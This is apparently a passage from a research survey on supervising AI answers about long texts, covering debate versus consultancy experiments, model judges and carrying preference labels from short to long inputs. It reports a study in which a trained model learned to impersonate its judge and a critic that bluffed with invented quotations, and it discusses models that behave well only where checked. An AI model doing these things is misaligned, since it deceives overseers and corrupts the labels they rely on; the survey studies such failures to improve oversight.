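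### How far the results apply to long inputs

None of these experiments used inputs as long as a book. Saunders and colleagues used texts that take at most 12 minutes to read. Jain and colleagues' raters checked single sentences against the web, which is far longer than any book but easy to search. The best evidence on longer texts comes from the questions that Xu and colleagues took from QuALITY, whose stories average about 5,000 tokens.

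On 180 of these questions, the majority vote of unaided raters was right 61.1% of the time and GPT-5-mini 80.6%. Either the majority vote or the model was right on 89.4%, but routing by confidence did not improve on the model. The low-confidence test set had only 16 story questions. On those, individual raters were right 35.4% of the time alone and 54.2% with the model's top two answers, while the model was right on 62.5%. Subtasks brought the majority vote up to the model's 62.5%, but people supplied almost none of the answers because GPT-5-mini sent them only 0.5% of the subtasks on story questions.

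Suggestions seemed to help with stories by giving raters something specific to look for. On 10 of 30 low-confidence story questions, most raters adopted a correct suggestion where unaided raters had mostly missed the answer. On another seven, most raters answered wrongly despite a correct suggestion on the screen, apparently because they had already formed an opinion on first reading.

Over-reliance is probably worse with books, because checking takes longer. Xu and colleagues found that raters tended to use wrong suggestions as a shortcut on tedious questions, and searching a novel for an event that isn't in it is very tedious. Some checking may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. In one experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. In another, reading arguments for both possible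 answers made participants more accurate where the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

Critiques and quotations with page references should hold up better than verdicts as inputs get longer, because a rater can check one cited page as quickly in a 900-page report as in a short story. This applies only to flaws that one passage can confirm, not to judging how important an omitted detail is.

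Routing would also save less reading than the share of items sent to people suggests. Jain and colleagues' threshold sent about 15% of sentences to people. If each preference label concerned a different book, sending 15% of the pairs to people would avoid 85% of the reading. But if a developer checked 20 claims in each summary, and each claim had an independent 15% chance of going to a person, 96% of summaries would have at least one claim for a person to check (1 − 0.85²⁰), so someone would still have to consult nearly every book.

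## Judging between two models that argue over an unread text

When only one model helps, a rater who can't check its help has to trust it. Debate adds a second model whose task is to show that the first is wrong. For example, one model might quote the chairman's testimony, on page 40 of an inquiry report, that nobody warned the board. An opponent with the whole report then has a reason to quote page 700, where the inquiry concludes that he was lying. The rater sees both passages without having to find them.

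### Debate and consultancy

In most experiments on reading and debate, researchers take a question about a short story from QuALITY and keep two of its answers, the right one and a tempting wrong one. Two debaters have the story, and each argues for one answer. The judge, who stands in for the rater, sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. Software marks a quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word, so debaters can choose misleading passages but can't pass off invented ones as genuine.

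One question is about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The debater defending the wrong answer quotes the ship's fear of displeasing its masters and infers that the masters must be bounty hunters. The other debater replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge without the story can't confirm this, but can see that the first debater hasn't quoted any mention of them, even though such a quote would help its case. Debate can thus expose invented events, which are hard to catch by searching for relevant passages.

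Researchers test what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. They assign that answer at random, so the adviser is wrong half the time. The judge can usually ask questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge in a consultancy.

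The match is especially close for long inputs because, like the judge, a rater who has read a summary with supporting quotations but not the book sees only what the model selected. The experiments therefore measure such a rater's accuracy almost directly, although real models do not deliberately argue for wrong answers half the time.

### Arguments added to a story the judge could skim

The first two experiments let judges see the story for a limited time. In the single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, crowd workers had 90 seconds with the story and did better when they also saw quotations for both answers. A third condition added an argument of up to 500 characters for each answer, which did not help further. Workers typically spent 57 seconds on a question with arguments and 54 seconds on one without, so many may have barely read the arguments. Those who said they had read them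 were no more accurate than those who said they had ignored them.

Each writer had argued without seeing the other side's case, so a follow-up study tested whether replies would help. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers hired writers to attack the existing arguments. Sixteen judges, the better half of a trial group, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. After both rounds, judges with arguments were right on 72.2% of questions and wrong on 20.7%. Judges with only the story and quotations were right on 74.8% and wrong on 17.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

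The researchers then changed the incentives so that judges did best by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Wrong answers fell to about 13% with or without arguments. Poor writing probably doesn't explain why the arguments didn't help, since the researchers rated them above 7 out of 10 on average.

### Judges who could not see the story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The stories averaged 27,700 characters. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, so the two debaters together could reveal up to 1.8% of an average story per round. A consultant had twice a debater's allowance. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

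Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter than consultancies (2.7 rounds versus 4.0) and revealed less of the story on average (3.5% versus 5.8%). When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted that answer 40% of the time.

The judges also stated how confident they were, and earned a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t

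where p is the probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who stopped at once and gave each answer 50% would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 of the latter figure. Judges in consultancies chose the right answer fairly often, but their confidence was worth no more than a coin toss because they were sometimes very sure of a wrong answer.

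Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. About 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one.

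A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better debates from GPT-4 Turbo. They generated 16 versions of each argument and had a model without the story pick the most persuasive. Debates ran for three rounds, with each transcript limited to 900 words. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% when given only the question and the two answers. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time under the same three conditions.

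Model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. But judges' accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. This difference matters for training because training rewards a model for winning the judge's approval.

### Why hiding the story changed the result

| Experiment | What judges had without debate | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
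|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds with the story, quotations for both answers | 72–74% | no clear gain |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | The story for a limited time, quotations for both answers | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | One adviser with quotations | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | One adviser with quotations | 78% | 88% |

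Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons for the difference: their debates could continue for as long as the judge wanted, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could not skim the story. Later results favor the third. Khan and colleagues' debates had a fixed length, and human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could interact with the debaters. Model judges did best after one or two rounds. More rounds may still help human judges, since a quarter of the judges' mistakes in Michael and colleagues' experiment came in debates that the judge ended after one round.

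Debaters' skill matters. When Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with weaker models, human judges became less accurate. Weak debating could explain why GPT-4's debates failed in 2023, but not why the human arguments failed in 2022, since those were well written.

The condition without debate also differed, because Parrish and colleagues gave those judges quotations for both answers, while a consultancy judge gets quotations for only one. If most of the benefit of debate comes from seeing evidence for both sides, the judges in the 2022 experiments already had most of that benefit before they read any arguments.

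In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested this with a language model as the judge. They hid the stories from the judge and added the parts of a debate one at a time.

| What the model judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged together | 75% |
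| Two debaters who could answer each other | 77% |

Seven of the nine points came from having a case for each answer, and only two from letting the debaters answer each other's arguments. Khan and colleagues found that their model judge was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, because the arguments helped the side defending the wrong answer. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone. Both tests used model judges, but they fit the 2022 results with human judges, in which quotations helped and arguments did not. A developer could therefore try showing raters opposing quotations before running a full debate.

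Debates without a text to quote also seem less effective. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of little-known scientific and technological topics. They chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not raise it. The gain of 16 points is large, but 57.6% is far below the 88% in Khan and colleagues' study. The questions and the judges' starting beliefs also differ between the studies, so the missing quotations may explain only part of the gap.

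### How judges still go wrong

Khan and colleagues collected 953 human judgments in their main test. Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. The researchers compared the transcripts of all 161 wrong judgments with the stories.

| Cause | Wrong consultancies | Wrong debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 74% | – |
| Side with the right answer chose its quotations badly | 13% | 67% |
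| Debater with the right answer did not respond to the opponent | – | 26% |
| Judge misread or overlooked something | 11% | 25% |
| Right answer was hard to show with quotations | 5% | 26% |
| Right answer required large inferences | 4% | 14% |

A dishonest consultant could quote passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoid the ones that refuted it. Judges asked questions to draw out the missing evidence but usually failed. An honest consultant also had no contrary evidence to show, so judges could not tell whether such evidence was hidden or did not exist. A rater who gets quotations from a single model has the same problem.

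Debaters with the right answer often failed to quote a passage from the story that would have settled the question. Some repeated earlier quotations instead. Michael and colleagues found the same weakness in 46% of the wrong judgments in human debates. Better debaters should make fewer such mistakes, but the decisive passage is harder to find in a novel than in a short story. The tests of claim checking showed that recent models can answer almost every question when given the right chapter and still fail when they have to find it.

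Judges were more accurate when they were more confident. Keeping only debates in which the judge was at least 75% confident left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. Combining several judges' answers to each question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. Khan and colleagues could not determine whether combining answers mainly corrected for judges' lapses or for debaters' bad arguments.

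### From two fixed answers to summaries of books

In all the story experiments, exactly one of the two answers was right. Two summaries of a novel, however, can share an error, or each can be better than the other in some respect. If both summaries of the inquiry report omit the destroyed warning, the debaters defending them have little reason to mention it.

A different form of debate avoids this problem. One model writes an answer, another criticizes it, and the judge decides whether to accept it. The critic gains by pointing out the omission and can quote the page that proves it. But every short summary of a long report omits most of its facts, so a critic can always find an omission, and a quotation may not show the judge whether that omission matters.

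Quotations also suit some kinds of evidence better than others. The average human debate revealed about 970 characters, which was 3.5% of a short story but would be only about 0.2% of a 90,000-word novel. The lower percentage does no harm when one passage can settle the question. But a debater who wanted to show that a resentment grows through twenty small signs, and needed a 100-character quotation for each, would need eight turns under Michael and colleagues' limit. Debate can still handle more than simple lookups, since their questions required more than one or two sentences of context. Michael and colleagues saw the small share revealed as promising for larger bodies of text, while Khan and colleagues called it an open question whether their own results extend to such texts.

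Consultancy may also be too easy to beat, since a real model is usually right more than half the time. In Michael and colleagues' data, judges accepted 40% of wrong answers from consultants, and the overall accuracy of 74% implies that they rejected about 12% of right ones. For a rough estimate, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and judges in debates err 16% of the time on both right and wrong answers.

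| Method | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| Consultancy | 108 | 40 | 85% |
| Debate | 144 | 16 | 84% |

Debate no longer has the highest accuracy, but it leads judges to accept far fewer wrong answers. Judges who knew that the model was usually right would probably accept more answers, both right and wrong, so the actual figures would differ. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) argues that accepted errors are worse for training because they teach the policy that flawed answers are good enough, whereas a wrongly rejected answer only goes unrewarded.

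Elasky and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, on programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. The consultant defended its own answer instead of an assigned one, and debate added a critic that could agree or disagree. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, cutting the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without checking it. Checking a critic's claims is hard for a judge who has not read the book, because that judge can verify little beyond quotations.

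Elasky and colleagues add that debate's advantage on stories shrinks when the judge can see the text, so part of the gain may come from finding evidence rather than reasoning better about it. This is only a partial objection, because finding evidence is much of the problem for a rater who will never read the book. But real raters can usually at least search the file. Parrish and colleagues' workers could do so, and they gained nothing from the arguments. Jain and colleagues showed contrasting verdicts to raters who had search results, and overall accuracy did not improve either.

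Reading the text is still the better standard when someone has time to do it. People who read the whole story answer about 89% of QuALITY's hard questions correctly, and Michael and colleagues estimate that 92.5% is possible on the questions they selected. Debate comes close to this accuracy, but it does not save time on short stories. Khan and colleagues' judges spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgments, or more than nine minutes each. Pang and colleagues' readers, who read each story in full, needed at most three minutes per question. Debate would save much more time on a novel that takes 12 hours to read, but none of the experiments described here used a text that long.

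### Training models to debate

Debate would be of little use for training if it produced accurate labels only with unoptimized models. Researchers at Anthropic tested this early on by training models to win debates about QuALITY stories. Their model judge's accuracy rose from 73% to 78% during training, according to the slides *Alignment Workshop 2023* (2023), though Arnesen and colleagues do not consider the increase significant. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) adds that debaters could quote as much of the story as they liked, and that the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant.

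Arnesen and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model in the same setting. The model wrote two versions of each speech, and training raised the probability of the one the judge found more convincing. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human judgments of earlier debates. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 questions, although nobody told the debaters which answers were right. Training consultants to persuade the same judge did not improve accuracy. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultants appeared to quote less.

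Debate training can also stop a model from learning to exploit its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model solve mathematics problems and rewarded it based on a weaker model's verdicts. By 60% of the way through training without a critic, almost all its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's verdicts became less reliable, and the share of correct solutions fell. When the researchers also trained the model to criticize its solutions, rewarding it for convincing the judge that they were wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed there. Training directly on the known answers reached 77.3%.

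The policy learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge saw two solutions side by side, as for a preference label, than when it saw one at a time.

The researchers also had to limit the critic to 150 words, because without a limit it won almost every time by writing at length. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it still bluffed and invented quotations from the solutions. With a book, software could catch invented quotations, but not genuine ones that were misleading. A limit of 150 words would also leave little room for evidence from many chapters. Kenton and colleagues list summarizing long documents among the tasks that most need such a method, but warn that sound arguments may be harder to tell from merely plausible ones when no one can verify the answer.

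## Labels from model judges and labels carried over from short inputs

In most of the methods described so far, a person still decides which answer is better. Developers who have published how they train models on long inputs mostly don't have people judge the answers to those inputs. Some have a model do the judging. Others collect preference labels only on inputs short enough to read and rely on the policy to generalize to long ones. Both approaches cost far less than paying people to read the long inputs. But a model judge can also miss things in a long text, and labels on short inputs can't cover mistakes that are possible only on long ones, such as losing track of events in the third chapter by the last.

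### What developers report doing

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta's developers used models to produce training data for long inputs after finding human annotation impractical. For questions, they cut long documents into pieces of 8,000 tokens, had an earlier Llama model write a question and answer about a random piece, and trained the new model to answer from the whole document. For summaries, they had a model summarize the pieces and then summarize the summaries, as in Wu and colleagues' trees but without raters. For code, they removed a file that at least five others depended on, then asked the model which files needed it and what code was missing.

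They used these examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Fine-tuning on short examples alone had made the model significantly worse on long inputs. A mix with 0.1% long examples gave the best overall results on long and short tasks.

The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. It defines the score of an answer y to an input x as

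r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

and puts this score into the Bradley-Terry loss. An answer scores well if training has made it more probable than it was before, so each label raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For this stage, Meta's developers used only short inputs. They saw no harm to performance on long inputs as long as the fine-tuned model was already good at long tasks, and they suspected that DPO's smaller number of training steps was the reason. This is weaker than finding that the short labels improved long answers.

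Alibaba's Qwen team reports that training on short inputs improved its models' answers about long texts. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says the team used only short inputs in reinforcement learning because training on long ones takes a lot of computing power and few reward models can score long tasks properly. *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes models that accept a million tokens. It calls human annotation of long tasks "expensive and unreliable", and the preference pairs it used were at most 8,192 tokens long. After three models were trained on these pairs, their scores on LongBench-Chat, a test of answers about long texts, rose from 7.32 to 8.08, from 8.56 to 8.76 and from 7.60 to 8.34 out of 10.

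LongBench-Chat has only 50 questions, so the smallest of these gains could easily be chance. Its texts average about 36,000 words or Chinese characters, far less than a million tokens. The baseline models also had no preference training. Preference training can improve tone, format and attention to instructions at any length, so scores could rise even if the models learned nothing about handling long texts. To find out what models don't learn from labels on short inputs, researchers have to compare those labels with labels on long inputs.

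Using labels from short inputs may seem to work because the preferences learned from them also apply to long inputs, in which case developers can avoid most of the labelling problem. But it may also seem to work because users rarely check answers about long texts closely enough to notice errors, and developers may rely on it because methods such as debate are expensive and unproven. Relying on it would be most dangerous with a model that behaved well only where people could check its work, because its bad behavior would never show up on the short inputs that people label.

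### A model judge that works in pieces

*LongReward* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to judge answers to questions about long texts. GLM-4 scores each answer from 0 to 10 on four qualities.

| Quality | What the judge reads | How it arrives at a score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | The question and the answer | Writes an analysis, then gives a score |
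| Logicality | The question and the answer | Looks for contradictions and faulty reasoning, then gives a score |
| Faithfulness | Each factual statement, with the five most similar passages of 128 tokens | Counts full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0, then multiplies the average by 10 |
| Completeness | The whole text, in segments of 4,096 tokens | Extracts the points relevant to the question from every segment, then compares the answer with all of them |

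The final score is the average of the four. The researchers checked whole sentences instead of atomic claims, because models often copy sentences from the text and a search finds those easily. They also told the judge to skip sentences that state no facts, such as "In summary".

Suppose the question is what warnings the board in the 900-page inquiry report received and what it did about them. An answer makes ten statements, nine fully supported and one partly supported, so its faithfulness score is 9.5. But the answer omits that the board destroyed the engineer's warning. The judge marks the destruction as relevant when it reads the segment containing page 812, so the answer loses points for completeness.

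This is one of the few methods that search the whole text for what a response left out. Like a summary tree, it can still miss details such as the clerk's note about a missing file, because the judge reads each segment alone. It also works better for specific questions than for summaries, since nearly everything in a novel is relevant to a summary of it.

For a text of 64,000 tokens, the longest the researchers used, the judge reads 16 segments. With ten statements to check, scoring one answer takes about 30 calls to the model. But half of the final score comes from helpfulness and logicality, which the judge rates without seeing the text.

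### How often the judge agrees with people

Zhang, Hou and colleagues tested the scores on 464 pairs of answers that people had rated. The table shows how often each method picked the same answer as the people did.

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| All four scores | 66.2% |
| Without helpfulness | 63.1% |
| Without logicality | 62.3% |
| Without faithfulness | 57.8% |
| Without completeness | 57.8% |
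| A reward model that sees only the question and the answer | 58.3% |
| GLM-4 comparing both answers directly, with the whole text | 57.1% |

GLM-4 did no better with the whole text than a reward model that never saw it. Splitting the judgment into small steps helped the same model considerably, and the two scores that use the text contributed the most. But 66.2% is still modest when guessing would give 50%, and it is close to the accuracy estimated earlier for people choosing between two answers after 45 seconds with a short story. The margin of error is at least four points either way, and probably more because all the pairs concern the same 50 questions.

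The labels used in training may be more accurate than the judge's labels on random pairs of answers. For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers from the model being trained and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. These two usually differ more in quality than two random answers do. If quality and scores follow normal distributions and the judge's errors are random, a judge that is right on 66% of random pairs would be right on about 88% of pairs formed this way.

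That estimate fails if the judge has a consistent bias. For example, a judge that overrated long answers would tend to pick a long one as the best of ten, so choosing the extremes would also make the preferred answers unusually long.

Training on these pairs raised average scores on long tasks from 55.0 to 59.9 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 56.6 to 62.1 for GLM-4-9B, compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. GPT-4o scored the answers by comparing them with known correct ones. In a blind comparison on the 50 LongBench-Chat questions, two of the researchers preferred the trained Llama model's answer 54% of the time and the original's 8% of the time, and called the rest ties.

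The trained models also wrote much more. The Llama model's answers went from an average of 21.8 facts to 32.9, while the share of facts that another model judged to be supported rose slightly, from 91.9% to 92.9%. Answers from both models became more complete and more faithful on average, but they also contained slightly more unsupported facts. The Llama figures imply an increase from about 1.8 to 2.3 per answer, and for GLM-4-9B the number rose from about 1.6 to 1.8.

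### What short labels leave out

Zhang, Hou and colleagues also trained the same models on preference labels for short conversations, on labels for long inputs, and on both, a comparison that the developers' reports lack. The figures below are averages over four groups of long tasks.

| Preference labels used in training | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 56.6 |
| Long inputs, judged without the text | 56.2 | 59.9 |
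| Short inputs only | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| Long inputs, judged by LongReward | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| Short inputs and long inputs judged by LongReward | 61.2 | 61.6 |

Short labels alone produced about 70% of the gain from long labels for Llama and a little over 40% for GLM. This supports the developers' claim that preferences learned on short inputs carry over, but also shows that short labels don't provide everything long labels do. In the second row, a reward model that never saw the text still improved both models' answers about it, so a gain on long tasks is poor evidence that the labels were accurate.

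The long labels were far from perfect, and most of the test texts were around 10,000 words. The gap might be larger with better labels or book-length texts.

### 33,000 labels from one model

In *OpenGenAlign*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 label a whole preference dataset. It contains 33,000 training pairs, split equally among answers based on web pages, restaurant descriptions based on structured data, and summaries of BBC articles. The researchers drew each pair of responses from a pool of 12 models. They asked o3 to compare the two for invented content, completeness, wordiness and, for the web answers, citation of sources, giving more weight to the first two. They collected three judgments of each pair and took the majority.

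To check o3's labels, three annotators with journalism degrees judged 100 pairs from each group. Their majority vote matched o3's label on 77% of the web answers, 83% of the restaurant descriptions and 82% of the summaries, or 81% overall. These rates are at least as high as the 73% to 77% agreement between people in the short-summary study by Stiennon and colleagues.

The paper's reward model accepted at most 4,096 tokens, which a person can read in about 13 minutes, although the paper describes its subject as long-context generation. The 81% therefore shows how good o3's labels are when people can check them, not how good they would be for a book. The pairs may also have been easy to judge, because the answers came from models ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-4, and two answers from the same policy usually differ less. LongReward's judge agreed with people less often on longer texts, but it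 was also an older model and compared answers from a single model, so we can't tell from the two figures how much length matters.

The reward model trained on these labels agreed with o3 on 85.9% of new pairs. If its disagreements with o3 are unrelated to o3's disagreements with people, it would agree with people on about 72% (0.859 × 0.81 + 0.141 × 0.19). Policies trained with it beat their earlier versions in 88% and 81% of comparisons, but o3 judged those too, so matching a preference peculiar to o3 would count as an improvement. Two tests with known answers, whose questions require combining several documents, give better evidence. When the reward model chose the best of four answers, a small Llama model's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 39.3% on one test and from 8.7% to 15.0% on the other.

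### Judging on the passages that matter

When a few passages are enough for a judge to reach a verdict, developers can show it only those passages and use the verdict as the label for the full input. Labeling then takes as little work as it would for a short text, but the policy or reward model still trains on the full input.

Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, used this idea to train reward models for long inputs, because even strong models are unreliable judges when they read very long texts whole. (Their test results belong with reward models that do not read the input.) They made their first set of labels in four steps:

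1. Weaker models answer a question about a long text, which produces a mixture of good and bad answers.
2. The researchers identify the parts of the text that matter for judging the answers and set the rest aside.
3. Stronger models read only those parts, the question and the correct answer, then score each response and explain the score.
4. The researchers put the other parts back until the text reaches the intended length, up to 128,000 tokens, and attach the verdict to this longer input.

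For the next training stage, several strong models scored the answers separately. The researchers took the majority view and dropped cases without a clear consensus.

Giving the judges the correct answer makes their task much easier, but it limits the method to questions whose answers someone already knows. This excludes tasks such as summarizing a novel, which have no single correct answer. A person could be the judge instead. If the important passages come to 1,100 tokens, a rater could read them in about three and a half minutes.

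*S2L-RM* replaces the long text with a reference answer instead of selected passages. A fact-checking model first removes responses that differ too much from the reference. An ordinary reward model then scores each remaining response, using the question and the reference as context. Its developers report accurate labels in preliminary experiments.

The quality of the labels then depends on the reference. If the reference summary of the inquiry report omits the destroyed warning, the reward model gets no evidence that a response should include it. The fact-checker might even reject a better response for mentioning something that isn't in the reference. A person or model still has to read the long text well enough to write the reference.

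### Tying the long score to the short one

*SoLoPO* (2025) builds the same idea into the training loss. Write S for a short input that contains the relevant passages and L for a long input that contains the same passages among other material. Let w be the preferred answer and l the rejected one. For any scoring function r, the difference in scores on the long input is

r(L, w) − r(L, l) = [r(S, w) − r(S, l)] + [r(L, w) − r(S, w)] − [r(L, l) − r(S, l)]

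The first bracket is the score difference on the short input. The other two are the changes in each answer's score when the extra material is added. If neither score changes by more than d, the difference on the long input is at least the difference on the short input minus 2d. For example, if the scores differ by 1 on the short input and neither changes by more than 0.2, they still differ by at least 0.6 on the long one. The predicted probability of preferring w is then at least 65%, compared with 73% on the short input.

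The method therefore trains on two goals at once: ranking the answers correctly on the short input and keeping the scores the same on the long one. With the Bradley-Terry loss, this becomes

loss = −log sigmoid(r(S, w) − r(S, l)) + α |r(S, w) − r(L, w)|

where α sets the weight of the second goal. The second term covers only the preferred answer. The researchers reasoned that a rejected answer might make no use of the relevant passages (it might just say "No answer"), and they got better results by leaving it out. With the rejected answer's score free to change, the guarantee above no longer strictly holds.

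To test the method, the researchers used a collection of questions that require combining facts from several documents, with the relevant documents marked. They mixed the relevant documents with random unrelated ones to make short inputs averaging 1,100 tokens and long ones averaging 7,500. A model wrote 32 answers to each question, and a program selected preferred and rejected ones without human raters by checking them against the known answer. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO. LongBench v2 is the four-option test by Bai and colleagues.

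| Training | Questions on real documents | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.4 | 29.3 |
| Preference pairs on short inputs | 43.2 | 25.5 |
| Preference pairs on long inputs | 46.9 | 29.7 |
| SoLoPO | 47.8 | 35.2 |

On the first test, short pairs alone again produced most of the gain that long pairs did, about 70%. On LongBench v2, which has much longer inputs, short pairs lowered the score almost to the 25% expected from guessing. Meta's finding that short preference training does no harm may therefore not hold for every model. Qwen's base version could take in only 32,000 tokens before the researchers extended its window, so it may not have met Meta's condition that the model already be good at long tasks. With a different training algorithm, short pairs left the LongBench v2 score unchanged.

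SoLoPO beat training on long pairs by 0.9 points on the first test and by 5.5 on the second. So requiring the scores to match across the two inputs seems to help most when the texts are much longer than those used in training.

### When the chosen passages are not enough

Judging from selected passages assumes that someone can find the relevant ones and that nothing in the rest of the text would change the verdict. *SoLoPO* states this assumption and names translation as an exception, because a translator needs every sentence. The assumption was almost guaranteed to hold in its experiment, because the extra documents were random and unrelated. In a novel or an inquiry report, the extra material concerns the same people and events, so it could change the verdict.

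A judge might compare two answers to the question "Was the engineer the only person who warned the board?" One is yes. The other is no, because a clerk had written to the board in April. A search finds the passages about the engineer's warning in June but misses the only mention of the clerk's letter, in a footnote on page 633. A judge who reads only the selected passages sees no evidence of the letter and prefers the first answer.

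When the developer restores the full text for training, the example again includes page 633, and with it proof that the preferred answer is wrong. SoLoPO's second term would make this worse, because it penalizes the model for scoring the first answer lower when the input includes the footnote. A developer who did this often could teach a model to ignore evidence outside the most obvious passages, when long-input training is meant to teach it to use that evidence.

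Questions about themes, or about whether something happened first or never happened, have the same problem. In FABLES, GPT-4 Turbo checked claims better with the whole book than with selected quotations, which is weak evidence that the problem matters in practice.

Suppose judges are right 95% of the time when they see the decisive passages and 30% of the time when they don't, and the selection misses a decisive passage in one pair out of five. Label accuracy is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82%. As with raters who all see the same excerpt, majority voting would not catch most of these errors, and a rule like Tang and colleagues' would keep many of the wrong labels because the judges clearly agree on them.

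### A few expensive labels or many cheap ones

Developers could also pay for a small number of very careful labels. A budget of $2 million for 1,000 labels would allow $2,000 per label, enough for about ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time. Readers of novels cost less. At the $200 for 11 hours that Kim and colleagues paid, $2,000 would buy about 110 hours, enough for nine people to spend 12 hours each on a book and vote, or for two people to read a million tokens. If each label took one person five days, a hundred people would finish all 1,000 in 50 working days.

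Whether 1,000 labels are enough depends on how much the model has already learned. If it has learned most of what people want from preference training on short inputs, it may need only a few examples to apply that to long inputs.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied the trade-off between the number of labels and their accuracy, using short classification tasks such as choosing a sensible continuation of a text. They priced an accurate label at $1 and a less accurate one, from a small language model, at 10 cents. They trained a larger model on the cheaper labels first and the accurate ones second, and looked for the best mixture at each budget.

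| Budget | Share of cheap labels in the best mixture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | All | 60% |
| $65 | All | 70% |
| $257 | About 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | About 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | None | 87% |

Cheap labels worked best on very small budgets, because a few dozen accurate ones were too few to teach the task. Accurate labels alone worked best on large budgets, and a mixture worked best in between. At $257, roughly half the money went to each kind, so most of the labels were cheap ones. Larger models needed fewer accurate labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on exam questions with only ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's training service accepted.

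The result for larger models favors spending $2,000 per label, since the models developers now train are far more capable. But the price gap for long inputs is much wider than the tenfold gap in the table. Reading a book takes 12 hours, about 400 times as long as the 1.8 minutes needed to produce one leaf label in a summary tree. A gap that wide would keep cheap labels worthwhile at larger budgets. Mallen and Belrose also chose tasks that models largely learn before fine-tuning, and they caution that their findings may not extend to less familiar tasks. Judging what a summary of a 900-page report should include may be one of those less familiar tasks.

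A developer can also combine the two kinds of label in a reward model. The developer could train it on several hundred thousand cheap labels, then train a second output to predict how the expensive labels differ from the cheap ones on 1,000 inputs that have both. If the cheap labels regularly fail to reflect omissions, the second output might learn to correct for that. But if only one in ten of those inputs showed the problem, it would have just 100 examples to learn from.

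A developer who trained only on cheap labels would still benefit from a thousand expensive ones, because comparing the two would measure the accuracy of the cheap labels to within about three percentage points. Zhang, Hou and colleagues made this comparison on a smaller scale with their 464 pairs, for texts a little under half the length of a typical novel.

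## Long video: rating from captions, frames and clips

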